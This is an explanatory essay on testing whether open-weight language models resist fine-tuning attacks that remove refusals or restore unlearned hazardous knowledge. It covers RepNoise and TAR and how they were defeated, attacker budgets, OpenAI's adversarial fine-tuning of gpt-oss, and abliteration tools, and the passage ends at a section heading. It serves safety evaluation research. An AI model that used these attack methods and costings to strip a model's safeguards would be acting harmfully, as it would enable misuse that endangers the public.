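# Choosing the attacker in tamper-resistance studies: attack budget, training steps, knowledge, seeds and reporting

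## What does it mean to say that a model resists re-training?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Meta's Llama models are well-known examples of these open-weight models.

Most developers train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and some also try to remove dangerous knowledge. These safeguards are properties of the model's weights. A company that runs its own model can back them up with moderation, monitoring and access controls. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) points out that these extra protections no longer apply once the weights are public. Anyone who has the weights can also train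 the model further until the safeguards stop working, which researchers call tampering. Several groups have published methods meant to make safeguards survive tampering.

### How an attacker re-trains a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a new and usually small set of examples. The training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually comes next. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient) and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

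One such update is a training step. The program computes each step from a batch of examples, often 32 or 64 of them. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. If it is too low, the model changes little in the steps available. If it is too high, the updates overshoot and can wreck the model. With batches of 64, one pass through 10,000 examples takes 157 steps, while 500 steps use 32,000 examples, or about 8 million tokens if each example is 256 tokens long. So an attack measured in examples may be similar to one measured in steps, or very different.

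A fine-tuning attack is this ordinary procedure with examples chosen to remove a safeguard, such as harmful questions paired with helpful answers.

In full fine-tuning, the attacker may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper. A model's weights sit in large tables (matrices), and LoRA freezes each table $W_0$ and trains two thin ones, $U$ and $V$, whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + UV.$$

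If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers in it. If $U$ has 16 columns and $V$ has 16 rows, LoRA adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many. LoRA is based on the assumption, explained in *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025), that the change a new task requires is simple enough for a product of thin matrices to capture. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that it cut the number of trained parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the GPU memory by a factor of three. After training, the user can fold the product into the original weights, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run than the original. An attacker therefore gives up very little by choosing LoRA over full fine-tuning.

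### Refusal and missing knowledge

Studies of tamper resistance mostly test two kinds of safeguard. The first is refusal, in which the model still has the harmful ability but declines to use it. After the attack, evaluators send the model harmful requests, and a classifier or a second language model scores how harmful the answers are, typically from 0 to 1. Ordinary refusal training is weak protection against tampering. Qi and colleagues cite several studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning removed the refusal behavior.

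Developers can instead try to make the model "unlearn" a hazardous subject. Evaluators then test what it still knows, usually with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Guessing gives about 25%, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no defence scores 70.5% on the biosecurity part. The score is an indirect measure of hazardous knowledge, because the questions cover expert knowledge close to the hazardous material but leave out the material itself.

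A low exam score can also mean that the knowledge is hidden rather than gone. Qi and colleagues took an unlearned model that scored about 25% on WMDP biosecurity, wrapped the same questions in Llama-3's standard chat format, and took the answers from the model's full replies. Accuracy rose above 45% without any training. The developers had independently found biology text in the data they used to preserve the model's other abilities, and a retrained version did not have the problem.

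### The claim, stated formally

Write $\theta$ for the released weights and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of attacks that the claim covers. Each attack $a$ turns $\theta$ into new weights $a(\theta)$. Let $g$ be the harmfulness score and $f$ the score on a general capability benchmark. The quantity that matters is the highest harmfulness that any allowed attack reaches while leaving the model useful:

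$$H_{\mathcal{A}}(\theta) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; g(a(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(a(\theta)) \ge 0.9\, f(\theta).$$

To say that the model resists re-training is to say that $H_{\mathcal{A}}(\theta)$ stays at or below some threshold $\phi$ fixed in advance.

The part after "subject to" is the capability condition. The 10% allowance comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing open-weight models against many attacks. It measures capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. One of its results shows why a condition is needed. Tuning a full fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B purely for harmfulness cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but may have been unable to give much real help. The 10% figure is a convention, and loosening it to 20% raised the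 harmfulness scores further, sharply for two of the smaller models.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) defines resistance as the smallest number of training steps that pushes $g$ above $\phi$, and calls a defence viable if that is more steps than the attacker can run. Equivalently, if $\mathcal{A}_t$ contains every attack of at most $t$ steps, resistance is the smallest $t$ at which $H_{\mathcal{A}_t}(\theta)$ exceeds $\phi$.

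Because the definition takes a maximum, adding attacks to $\mathcal{A}$ can raise $H$ but never lower it. No study can run every attack in a large $\mathcal{A}$, so the worst result it finds is only a lower bound on $H$. Failed attacks make the claim that a model resists re-training more plausible, but a single successful attack refutes it.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Two defended models, P and Q, go through the same five attacks, and the threshold $\phi$ is 0.5.

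| Attack | P: harmfulness | P: capability lost | Q: harmfulness | Q: capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, low learning rate | 0.06 | 1% | 0.31 | 2% |
| Full fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 0.08 | 3% | 0.34 | 3% |
| Full fine-tuning, very high learning rate | 0.94 | 55% | 0.92 | 60% |
| LoRA, low learning rate | 0.07 | 2% | 0.33 | 1% |
| LoRA, high learning rate | 0.81 | 4% | 0.36 | 5% |

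The very high learning rate ruins both models, so the capability condition excludes it. An attacker can run all four remaining attacks, then keep and share the best result, which is 0.81 on P and 0.36 on Q. P therefore fails the test and Q passes, although P looks safer by its mean over the four attacks, 0.26 against 0.34 for Q.

If the study had left LoRA out of $\mathcal{A}$, P's worst score would be 0.08 and Q's 0.34, so both would pass and P would look much stronger. If it had kept LoRA but dropped the capability condition, both would fail. The verdicts differ even though the models are the same. Every model is tamper-resistant if $\mathcal{A}$ is empty, and none is if $\mathcal{A}$ is unlimited, because an attacker with enough compute could train a model from scratch. The claim that a model resists fine-tuning therefore has no definite meaning unless the kind of fine-tuning is specified.

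Qi and colleagues compare the claim that a model resists re-training to a safe's rating. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover explosives, but it is useful because the limits are part of the rating.

Ordinary users sometimes weaken a safeguard by accident while fine-tuning for an innocent purpose, and the mean is useful to a developer who wants to know what typically happens in those cases. Hossain and colleagues also report the average over malicious attacks next to the maximum, as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would need to do. A defence that makes the average attacker work harder may be worth having too, as Qi and colleagues grant. But the mean doesn't support a claim about the worst case, and most people who ask whether a model resists re-training care about the worst case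 when the concern is severe misuse.

### Two defences from 2024

Much of what researchers know about testing claims that a model resists re-training comes from two defences, RepNoise and TAR. Their developers described the attacker they had in mind and released the defended weights, so other people could check the claims.

RepNoise, short for representation noising, protects refusals. Rosati and colleagues started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and merely routes around them, which would explain why they come back so fast. Their method targets the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next while processing a text. Before release, the developer trains the model on paired harmful and harmless examples with a loss in three parts:

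$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

$\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the ordinary loss on harmless text, and keeping it low keeps the model useful. $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the ordinary loss on harmful answers, and it carries a minus sign, so training pushes it up. The new term, $\ell_{\text{noise}}$, measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise at each layer. Training shrinks that distance, on the theory that activations resembling noise contain nothing a later attacker could use. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. The defence training has to include the early layers. When the team left them out, an attack with 10,000 examples brought harmfulness to 0.73, almost the level of an undefended model.

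The main test used Llama-2-7B-chat and BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful questions and answers. The attacker trained on 1,000 or 10,000 examples at one of three learning rates, so the test covered six members of $\mathcal{A}$ for this task. After 10,000 examples, the defended model's mean harmfulness was 0.12 or 0.13, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the undefended control. Qi and colleagues restate this as refusal of over 90% of the test questions, but the original table gives mean classifier scores, not refusal rates. Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that higher learning rates and more data could still defeat the method, and that even switching to a different set of harmful questions could break it.

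TAR (tampering attack resistance) is best known as a way to make it harder to restore knowledge that has been removed from a model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) builds it in two stages. An unlearning stage pushes the activations for hazardous text towards fixed random vectors, much as RepNoise does. This stage is fragile on its own, with WMDP biosecurity accuracy rising from 27.3% before attacks to an average of 61.6% after them.

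The second stage rehearses the attack. In each of 750 rounds, the training program runs a simulated fine-tuning attack of 64 steps on the current model, measures how the attack is going at points along the way, and then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the attack would go worse. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

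The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text are spread almost evenly over all tokens, which makes them useless. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ protects performance on other text, and the two $\lambda$s weight the two terms. Tracing exactly how a change in the starting weights would carry through 64 steps of training takes too much computation, so the program takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the starting weights. The team had also tried maximising the attacker's loss, but the resulting model's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, which gives little protection against an attacker who keeps training.

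The first edition of the paper, from August 2024, claimed that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". It cited 28 test attacks and up to 5,000 steps, though the team later revised the step count. For biosecurity, mean WMDP accuracy after the attacks was 31.3%, compared with 57% to 60% for four other unlearning methods. But Qi and colleagues note that the developers' own tests included a LoRA attack that largely broke the safeguard, and one such failure barely changes an average over so many attacks.

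Neither claim has held up. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues defeated both defences with attacks close to the original ones, in part by repeating runs. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), lists their critique of the evaluation methods among RepNoise's limitations.

### Capability before the attack

The capability condition compares the attacked model with the released one, so it doesn't detect damage that the defence did before release. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, overwriting the weights with noise would give strong tamper resistance but a useless model. They checked for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On subjects unrelated to the safeguard, the biosecurity model's score fell from 67.3% to 54.9%, a real loss but one that a developer might accept.

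Qi and colleagues ran the released biology model, in its corrected second version, through a wider set of tests before any attack.

| Test (score before any attack) | Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR biology model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| BBH, mixed reasoning | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2 | 32.2 |
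| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The MMLU score fell by about 16% and the GSM8K score by about 94%. Qi and colleagues attribute the collapse to often nonsensical output. MMLU probably understates this kind of damage, because picking one of four options is much easier than writing a coherent solution. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that the defended model had become more willing to answer harmful requests outside biology, possibly because the new training had eroded its original refusals.

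The damage extended to harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked 100 questions such as "What is microbiology?" and measured how garbled the answers were by their perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable to another language model. The undefended model's answers scored 3.8, the first TAR version's 5.0 and the corrected version's 16.4. Cleaning the training data had closed the chat-format loophole, but it also seems to have left the model unable to discuss even harmless biology coherently.

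RepNoise did better on this count. Its MMLU score went from 0.46 to 0.45, and Rosati and colleagues also required a defended model to learn harmless tasks about as well as an undefended one, which theirs did. This requirement matters because a model that breaks whenever anyone trains it would pass most tamper-resistance tests. TAR sometimes comes close to this. Tamirisa and colleagues report that where hazardous knowledge stayed suppressed after an attack, general accuracy was also low. They consider this a problem for the attacker, but concede that an innocent user whose data happened to include some of the restricted material would also end up with a poor model.

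A defence that damages the model before release also complicates the capability condition. Hossain and colleagues measured the untampered TAR model at about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model, with 0.08 of the gap due to answers in the wrong format. If the attacked model may score at most 10% below the defended model, it needs only about 0.16, so an attack can succeed by producing a barely competent model. If the 10% is measured from the undefended model instead, the attacked model needs about 0.41, and the defence passes unless the attacker also repairs the damage the defence did. I don't think either baseline is right on its own. A study should report both starting scores and count a large gap between them against the defence.

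The gap also affects how to read the harmfulness score. In the same tests, TAR's worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but some of that difference may reflect lost competence rather than resistance. Specific and convincing answers score higher, and a less capable model writes fewer of them whether or not it refuses.

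## Who is the strongest realistic attacker?

Which attacks a tamper-resistance claim has to cover depends on the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. Even for one model, the relevant attackers can differ greatly between harms. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assessed how much OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss could help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" risk threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, they expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that want to run more operations at once.

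Researchers have to ask who would want to cause the harm, what they could spend, what skill they have, and what they would do if the model didn't exist. They also have to distinguish the person who removes the safeguard from the person who uses the modified model. A novice who wants a pathogen probably can't run a large training job but can download a model from someone who did, so a safeguard against novices may still have to withstand experts.

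### The attacker moves last

The developer of an open-weight model has to settle on its defences before release, so the attacker can plan the whole attack afterwards, with full access to the weights. How much the attacker also knows about the defence is a separate question. If an attack fails, they can start again from an untouched copy without anyone seeing the failure. Nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

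In the notation of the formal claim, and leaving the capability condition aside, the developer is trying to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(T)} \; g(a(\theta)),$$

where $\mathcal{A}(T)$ contains every attack that people can run by date $T$. This set grows as researchers publish new methods and hardware gets cheaper, while the released $\theta$ stays as it is. The worst case can therefore only get worse, and a test before release covers only the attacks that its authors knew about.

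A developer can delay committing to an open-weight release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the release policy of the AI company Thinking Machines, calls release irreversible and proposes widening access in stages, starting with options such as monitored access to a hosted model. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) applied the policy to a new model in November 2026. The company offered the model with closed weights and planned to publish them a week later, once external safety testing was complete. A week is not long to act on a bad result, but the company could still decide to withhold the weights during that time.

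### What would the attacker do otherwise?

With no deadline and unlimited retries, an attacker stops for one of two reasons. They run out of resources, or something else becomes cheaper.

Let $B$ be the most an attacker can spend, $C_T$ the cost of tampering with the released model until it provides some harmful capability, and $C_A$ the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same capability. An attacker who could have afforded the alternative anyway saves

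$$S = \max(0,\; C_A - C_T)$$

because of the release. Suppose the alternative costs $40,000 and tampering with an undefended model costs $1,000. The release saves this attacker $39,000. A defence that raises the cost of tampering to $25,000 cuts the saving to $15,000, and one that raises it to $40,000 removes the saving altogether. Raising it further to $400,000 achieves nothing more, because the attacker would already be doing something else. A poorer attacker with only $10,000 can't afford the alternative, and the $25,000 defence is enough to stop them.

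So the strongest attacker worth simulating spends the smaller of $B$ and $C_A$. This is a more principled ceiling than the compute the research team happened to have.

The easiest alternative to tampering with a given model is usually to switch to another open model, and an attacker may lose little ability by doing so. In the benchmark table of Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling, released in July 2026, scored 87.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 88.8%. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety test on which higher scores are safer, Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. GPQA doesn't measure dangerous knowledge, but someone who wants a compliant assistant of roughly this ability would have less safety behavior to remove from DeepSeek's model.

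Searching the literature costs almost no money, though it takes time and some prior knowledge. A model that merely hides textbook facts offers little protection against a trained biologist, but it may still stop someone who wouldn't know what to look for.

Training a comparable model from scratch is the most expensive route, and a rough estimate is possible for Inkling. Thinking Machines reports that it trained the model on 45 trillion tokens, with 41 billion parameters active at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

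$$6 \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times (45 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}.$$

If a rented GPU sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and costs $2 to $3 an hour, this comes to about 7.7 million GPU-hours, or $15 million to $23 million. The estimate leaves out staff, data, failed experiments and all training after the first stage. Building a model also takes time, although the company says it developed Inkling from scratch in less than nine months (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An evaluator can ignore attackers who would spend far more than this estimate on tampering, since they could build their own model.

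### Does the ceiling hold up?

One of several weak points in the argument is that the ceiling can differ sharply between models. $C_A$ is close to zero for a model that is no better than other open models, because altered versions of those are already available to download. If the model is clearly ahead of them, the next alternative may be training from scratch, which costs tens of millions of dollars. The attacker's own budget then becomes the limit, and the ceiling hardly helps.

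Hiring an expert or questioning a monitored chatbot could also expose the attacker, whereas a model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. These risks belong in $C_A$, but nobody has a good way to value them in dollars, so an estimate that counts only money will tend to set the ceiling too low.

The comparison also changes over time. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reported scores of 41 for Inkling and 24 for gpt-oss-120b on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests. The best Chinese open models ranked higher still. Although gpt-oss was less than a year old, anyone looking for a capable model to misuse already had better options, so its safeguards mattered less. If alternatives keep improving, a ceiling set on release day will be cautious later on. But the cost of tampering may also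 fall, and it isn't obvious which change will be faster.

The most serious objection is that every developer can reason this way. If ten equally capable open models exist, protecting only one achieves almost nothing because the attacker can pick another, so each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little. Yet protecting all ten could achieve a lot. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own approach and warn that a series of releases could push open models to high or critical risk without any single large step. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what is already available.

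The ceiling is therefore a good way to set an evaluator's attack budget, but a much weaker reason to call a release safe.

### Three attackers

Three profiles cover most of the range of realistic attackers. The laptop price and the seven-figure budget come from published accounts, and the other entries are rough estimates.

| | Casual user | Competent individual | Well-funded team |
|---|---|---|---|
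| Money | About $400 for a laptop | $10,000 to $20,000 | $1 million to $10 million |
| Hardware | Own computer | Eight rented GPUs for a month | A large cluster |
| Skill | Can follow instructions | Has fine-tuned models before | Machine-learning engineers and experts in the harmful subject |
| Data | Whatever comes with the tool | Public datasets | Public, private and custom-made data |
| Time | Minutes to hours | About a month | Several months |
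| Best alternative | Someone else's altered model | Another open model | Another open model, its own experts, or training from scratch |

Two press reports from 2026 describe how little a casual user now needs to remove a model's guardrails. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, reports that the FT removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware. The tool's developer told the FT that he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report, quotes the head of an AI security company as saying that the job once took a senior data scientist but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Neither report describes a test on a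 model with a defence against tampering, such as RepNoise or TAR, so they show only how weak ordinary refusal training is.

They do reveal a gap in the threat models of those defences. The popular method in both reports, which its users call abliteration, edits the weights directly instead of fine-tuning them. RepNoise and TAR considered only fine-tuning. As far as anyone has tested, then, a defence could withstand a month of expensive training and still fail against a free tool. Attackers can't be ranked neatly from weak to strong, so a study of the well-funded team should also include the attacks a casual user would run.

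Model size gives some protection against the casual user. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 GB of GPU memory, according to its model card, and no ordinary laptop has that much. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 180 GB for the smaller model, which two rented H200 GPUs can provide. Other people can also host an altered model for users who lack the hardware.

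The competent individual rents that hardware. Using eight GPUs for 30 days takes 5,760 GPU-hours, which cost about $12,000 to $17,000 at the same $2 to $3 an hour. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 130 GB for the weights and optimiser state, plus some working memory, and eight H200s have over 1,000 GB. This attacker can therefore run both full fine-tuning and LoRA on models the size of those in the RepNoise and TAR papers, and repeat the attack many times. Larger models are harder to fine-tune because training takes more memory than running the model.

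The table's entry on skill will probably become outdated first. A ready-made tool does one thing, and its user is stuck if it fails. An AI coding agent, which writes and runs programs by itself, could read the error messages, change the settings and try again. Some open models are already good at this general kind of work. According to the Inkling card, GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, scores 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. But success on such tasks doesn't show whether an agent can break a strong defence. To measure that directly, researchers could give a defended model to people without machine-learning experience, let half of them use a coding agent, and compare how many in each group succeed and at what cost. Without such a trial for the defence in question, a developer shouldn't count on attackers lacking skill.

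### OpenAI plays the well-funded attacker

The most detailed published example of the third profile is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. This adversary was assumed to be unable to train a comparable model from scratch. The team then attacked a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own products. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.

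The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With mild tuning of the settings, refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities on benchmarks such as GPQA. The team then tried to make the model better at the dangerous subjects. For biology, it trained the model to browse the web while answering public and internal biology questions. It added synthetic exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, the task on which the model lagged furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system.

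The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both domains. In biology the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, and it also tested the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology benchmark | What it tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
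| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments from unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |

On four other tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The main finding that it falls short of o3 therefore depends on OpenAI's internal tests.

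In cybersecurity, the training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. No model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set, which may be feasible on an attacker's own machine but would be conspicuous against a live target. The team concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what open models already offered, and OpenAI counted the results among its reasons for releasing the model.

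Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss already didn't refuse. A competent individual could probably have got much of the same benefit for far less than seven figures, so the two stronger profiles may have been fairly close on this model. The gap could be wider on a model whose developer had removed dangerous knowledge, because the attacker would have to put it back, and a large team could train on a great deal of specialist text. Wallace and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't restore the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, which they say might have produced further gains.

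The test may have been too weak in other ways. The datasets were fairly small and included no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws, and the tools around the model were simple. On the other hand, few attackers have OpenAI's training software. The comparison with other models was also biased against gpt-oss, because the team attacked only its own model and left the three other open models unmodified. Those models' true worst-case scores are probably higher than their measured scores, which would make the contribution of gpt-oss smaller.

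Wallace and colleagues assumed that the refusals would fail and measured what the model could do without them. If that gives an attacker no more than they can get elsewhere, tamper resistance matters little for that harm. If it gives them much more, the safety of the release depends on the safeguard, which needs to be tested against the same attacker.

### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

Thinking Machines also asked mainly whether releasing Inkling would add risk beyond existing open models. It called a finding that Inkling doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and separately considered whether image and audio input, easy customisation or accessibility would make existing capabilities easier to misuse. The company ran internal tests and a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities. Four outside organisations also tested the model,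 including FAR.AI, which examined weapons-related and cyber capabilities. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

The result is plausible for a model that its own developer ranks behind several open competitors. GLM 5.2, for instance, beats it on most of the reasoning and coding tests in the model card. But although the company used "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model can do with its safeguards removed, the card doesn't report how much training, data or money went into them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company simulated a competent individual or a well-funded team.

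The card also advises developers to put filters around Inkling instead of relying on its refusals alone. This is sensible for a business with a public chatbot, but an attacker who runs the model privately will leave the filters out.

Thinking Machines treats the wider problem as unsolved. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026), it asked researchers how to estimate a safeguard's decline as a function of an attacker's "time, data, or optimization effort". The grants provide up to $50,000 in computing credits. That would let an outside researcher thoroughly test the attacks a competent individual could run, but it is at most a twentieth of the budget in OpenAI's scenario. Unless someone funds larger outside tests, only developers are likely to run the most expensive attacks on their models.

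### Worst case or average cost?

Qi and colleagues judge security claims by the worst case because a defence meant to prevent catastrophe fails if it cannot stop a determined adversary. Developers who make a broad claim for a defence must test it against the whole range of possible changes to the weights, or narrow the claim and test it fully within those limits.

The argument for making safety features harder for the average person to remove is that most people give up easily. An assistant professor of applied AI told the FT that removing them once took a more informed and persistent person, and that it has become much easier for the average one. Consistent with this, NPR reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The number and quality of open models also grew in those years, so easier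 tools don't explain the whole increase. Still, fewer people would probably remove a defence if doing so took a week of skilled work.

Only one attacker has to share an altered model for others to use it. The developer of the tool in the FT report counted more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads of them. That is about 3,700 downloads per model, although some will be repeats or automated. The average user of an altered model probably never attacked anything, and wouldn't need twice the effort to download one if the attack took twice the effort.

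The average effort an attack takes matters more when modified models are difficult to share. An attacker may need an unusual modification that nobody else has made, or may want to keep it secret. Hosting sites can also take down harmful versions, which would force more people to do the work themselves. But a claim about catastrophic misuse should assume that the most capable attacker willing to publish a modified model will publish it.

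### A limited claim, like a safe's rating

The TL-15 rating for safes names an attacker, a set of tools and a limit of 15 minutes. A developer could write an equally specific claim for a model:

> An expert who knows the defence can't fine-tune the model to score above 35% on the WMDP biosecurity questions without reducing its general capability by more than 10%. This holds for full fine-tuning or LoRA on public data, with any number of attempts and up to $20,000 of GPU time. The claim doesn't cover direct edits to the weights or training on private data. It was tested in October 2026.

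The hypothetical developer makes no claim about a team with a seven-figure budget, and a buyer or regulator can easily see that. The claim is still useful if the harm in question comes mostly from individuals, or if the best alternative costs less than $20,000.

A time limit makes sense for a safe because a burglar has to leave before somebody notices. Nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model, so a limit of 15 minutes, or even 15 weeks, would be arbitrary. The cost of the attacker's best alternative is a better basis for the number in the claim, because beyond that point the attacker would do better to try something else. Opening one safe also leaves others of the same type locked, whereas a stripped model can spread to anyone. The $20,000 in the example therefore has to cover the total spending of everyone who cooperates on an attack, not what each person spends alone.

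## How large should the attack budget be, and in which units?

A claim that covers attackers with up to $20,000 is testable only if researchers can tell what an attack costs. Most papers on tamper resistance give the length of an attack in training steps, but the number of tokens per step varies widely. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) attacked its models for up to 10,000 steps of at most 32,768 tokens each. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) attacked its models for 5,000 steps of 262,144 tokens each. The second attack used half as many steps but processed at least four times as many tokens.

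### From steps to dollars

Multiplying the number of steps $s$, the examples per batch $b$ and the tokens per example $\ell$ gives the number of tokens, $D$. The rule of thumb from the Inkling estimate then gives the compute $F$, in arithmetic operations, for a model with $N$ parameters:

$$D = s \times b \times \ell, \qquad F \approx 6\,N D.$$

Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass takes about four more. LoRA still runs both passes through the frozen weights, but it doesn't compute gradients for those weights, which saves roughly a third of the compute.

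Dividing $F$ by the speed a GPU actually achieves gives the running time, and multiplying that time by the hourly rental price gives the cost. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that most training uses. Training reaches only a fraction of that speed, and this fraction is called the utilisation. Maiwald and colleagues assume 34% utilisation and a rental price of $4 an hour. On those assumptions, one exaFLOP ($10^{18}$ operations) costs about $3.30.

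The longest attack in Deep Ignorance, on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, works out as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Reported in the paper | 305 million |
| Compute | 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million | 12.6 exaFLOPs |
| H100 time | 12.6 exaFLOPs ÷ (34% of 989 trillion per second) | 10.4 hours |
| Money | 10.4 hours × $4 | $42 |

With 16 examples per step and 2,048 tokens per example, 10,000 steps would use 328 million tokens. The reported figure is slightly lower, probably because some examples were shorter than the 2,048-token limit.

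Other reasonable assumptions give a similar answer. O'Brien and colleagues measured 56% utilisation when they first trained their models, and at that rate the attack would take 6.3 hours and cost $25. Maiwald and colleagues instead start from the reported running time of about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. They assume this covers all four attack runs, allow about 10 GPU-hours per run, and estimate a cost of $50 per run, or "less than $100" to be safe. The original sentence could also mean 17 hours for each run, in which case one run would cost $170 at the same $5 per GPU-hour.

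The price rises with model size. Putting the same 305 million tokens through Inkling, which has 41 billion active parameters, would cost about $250 at 34% utilisation. The actual cost would probably be higher, because an attacker would have to split a model of that size across many GPUs, and exchanging data between them takes time.

A dollar figure alone isn't enough either. Wallace and colleagues described a seven-figure budget for the attack on gpt-oss, but, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, they didn't report the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps. Readers therefore can't tell how much of that budget the attack used. GPU prices also change from month to month. If a study reports tokens, compute and GPU-hours along with the dollar figure, readers can recalculate the cost with their own prices.

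### What Deep Ignorance tested for $42

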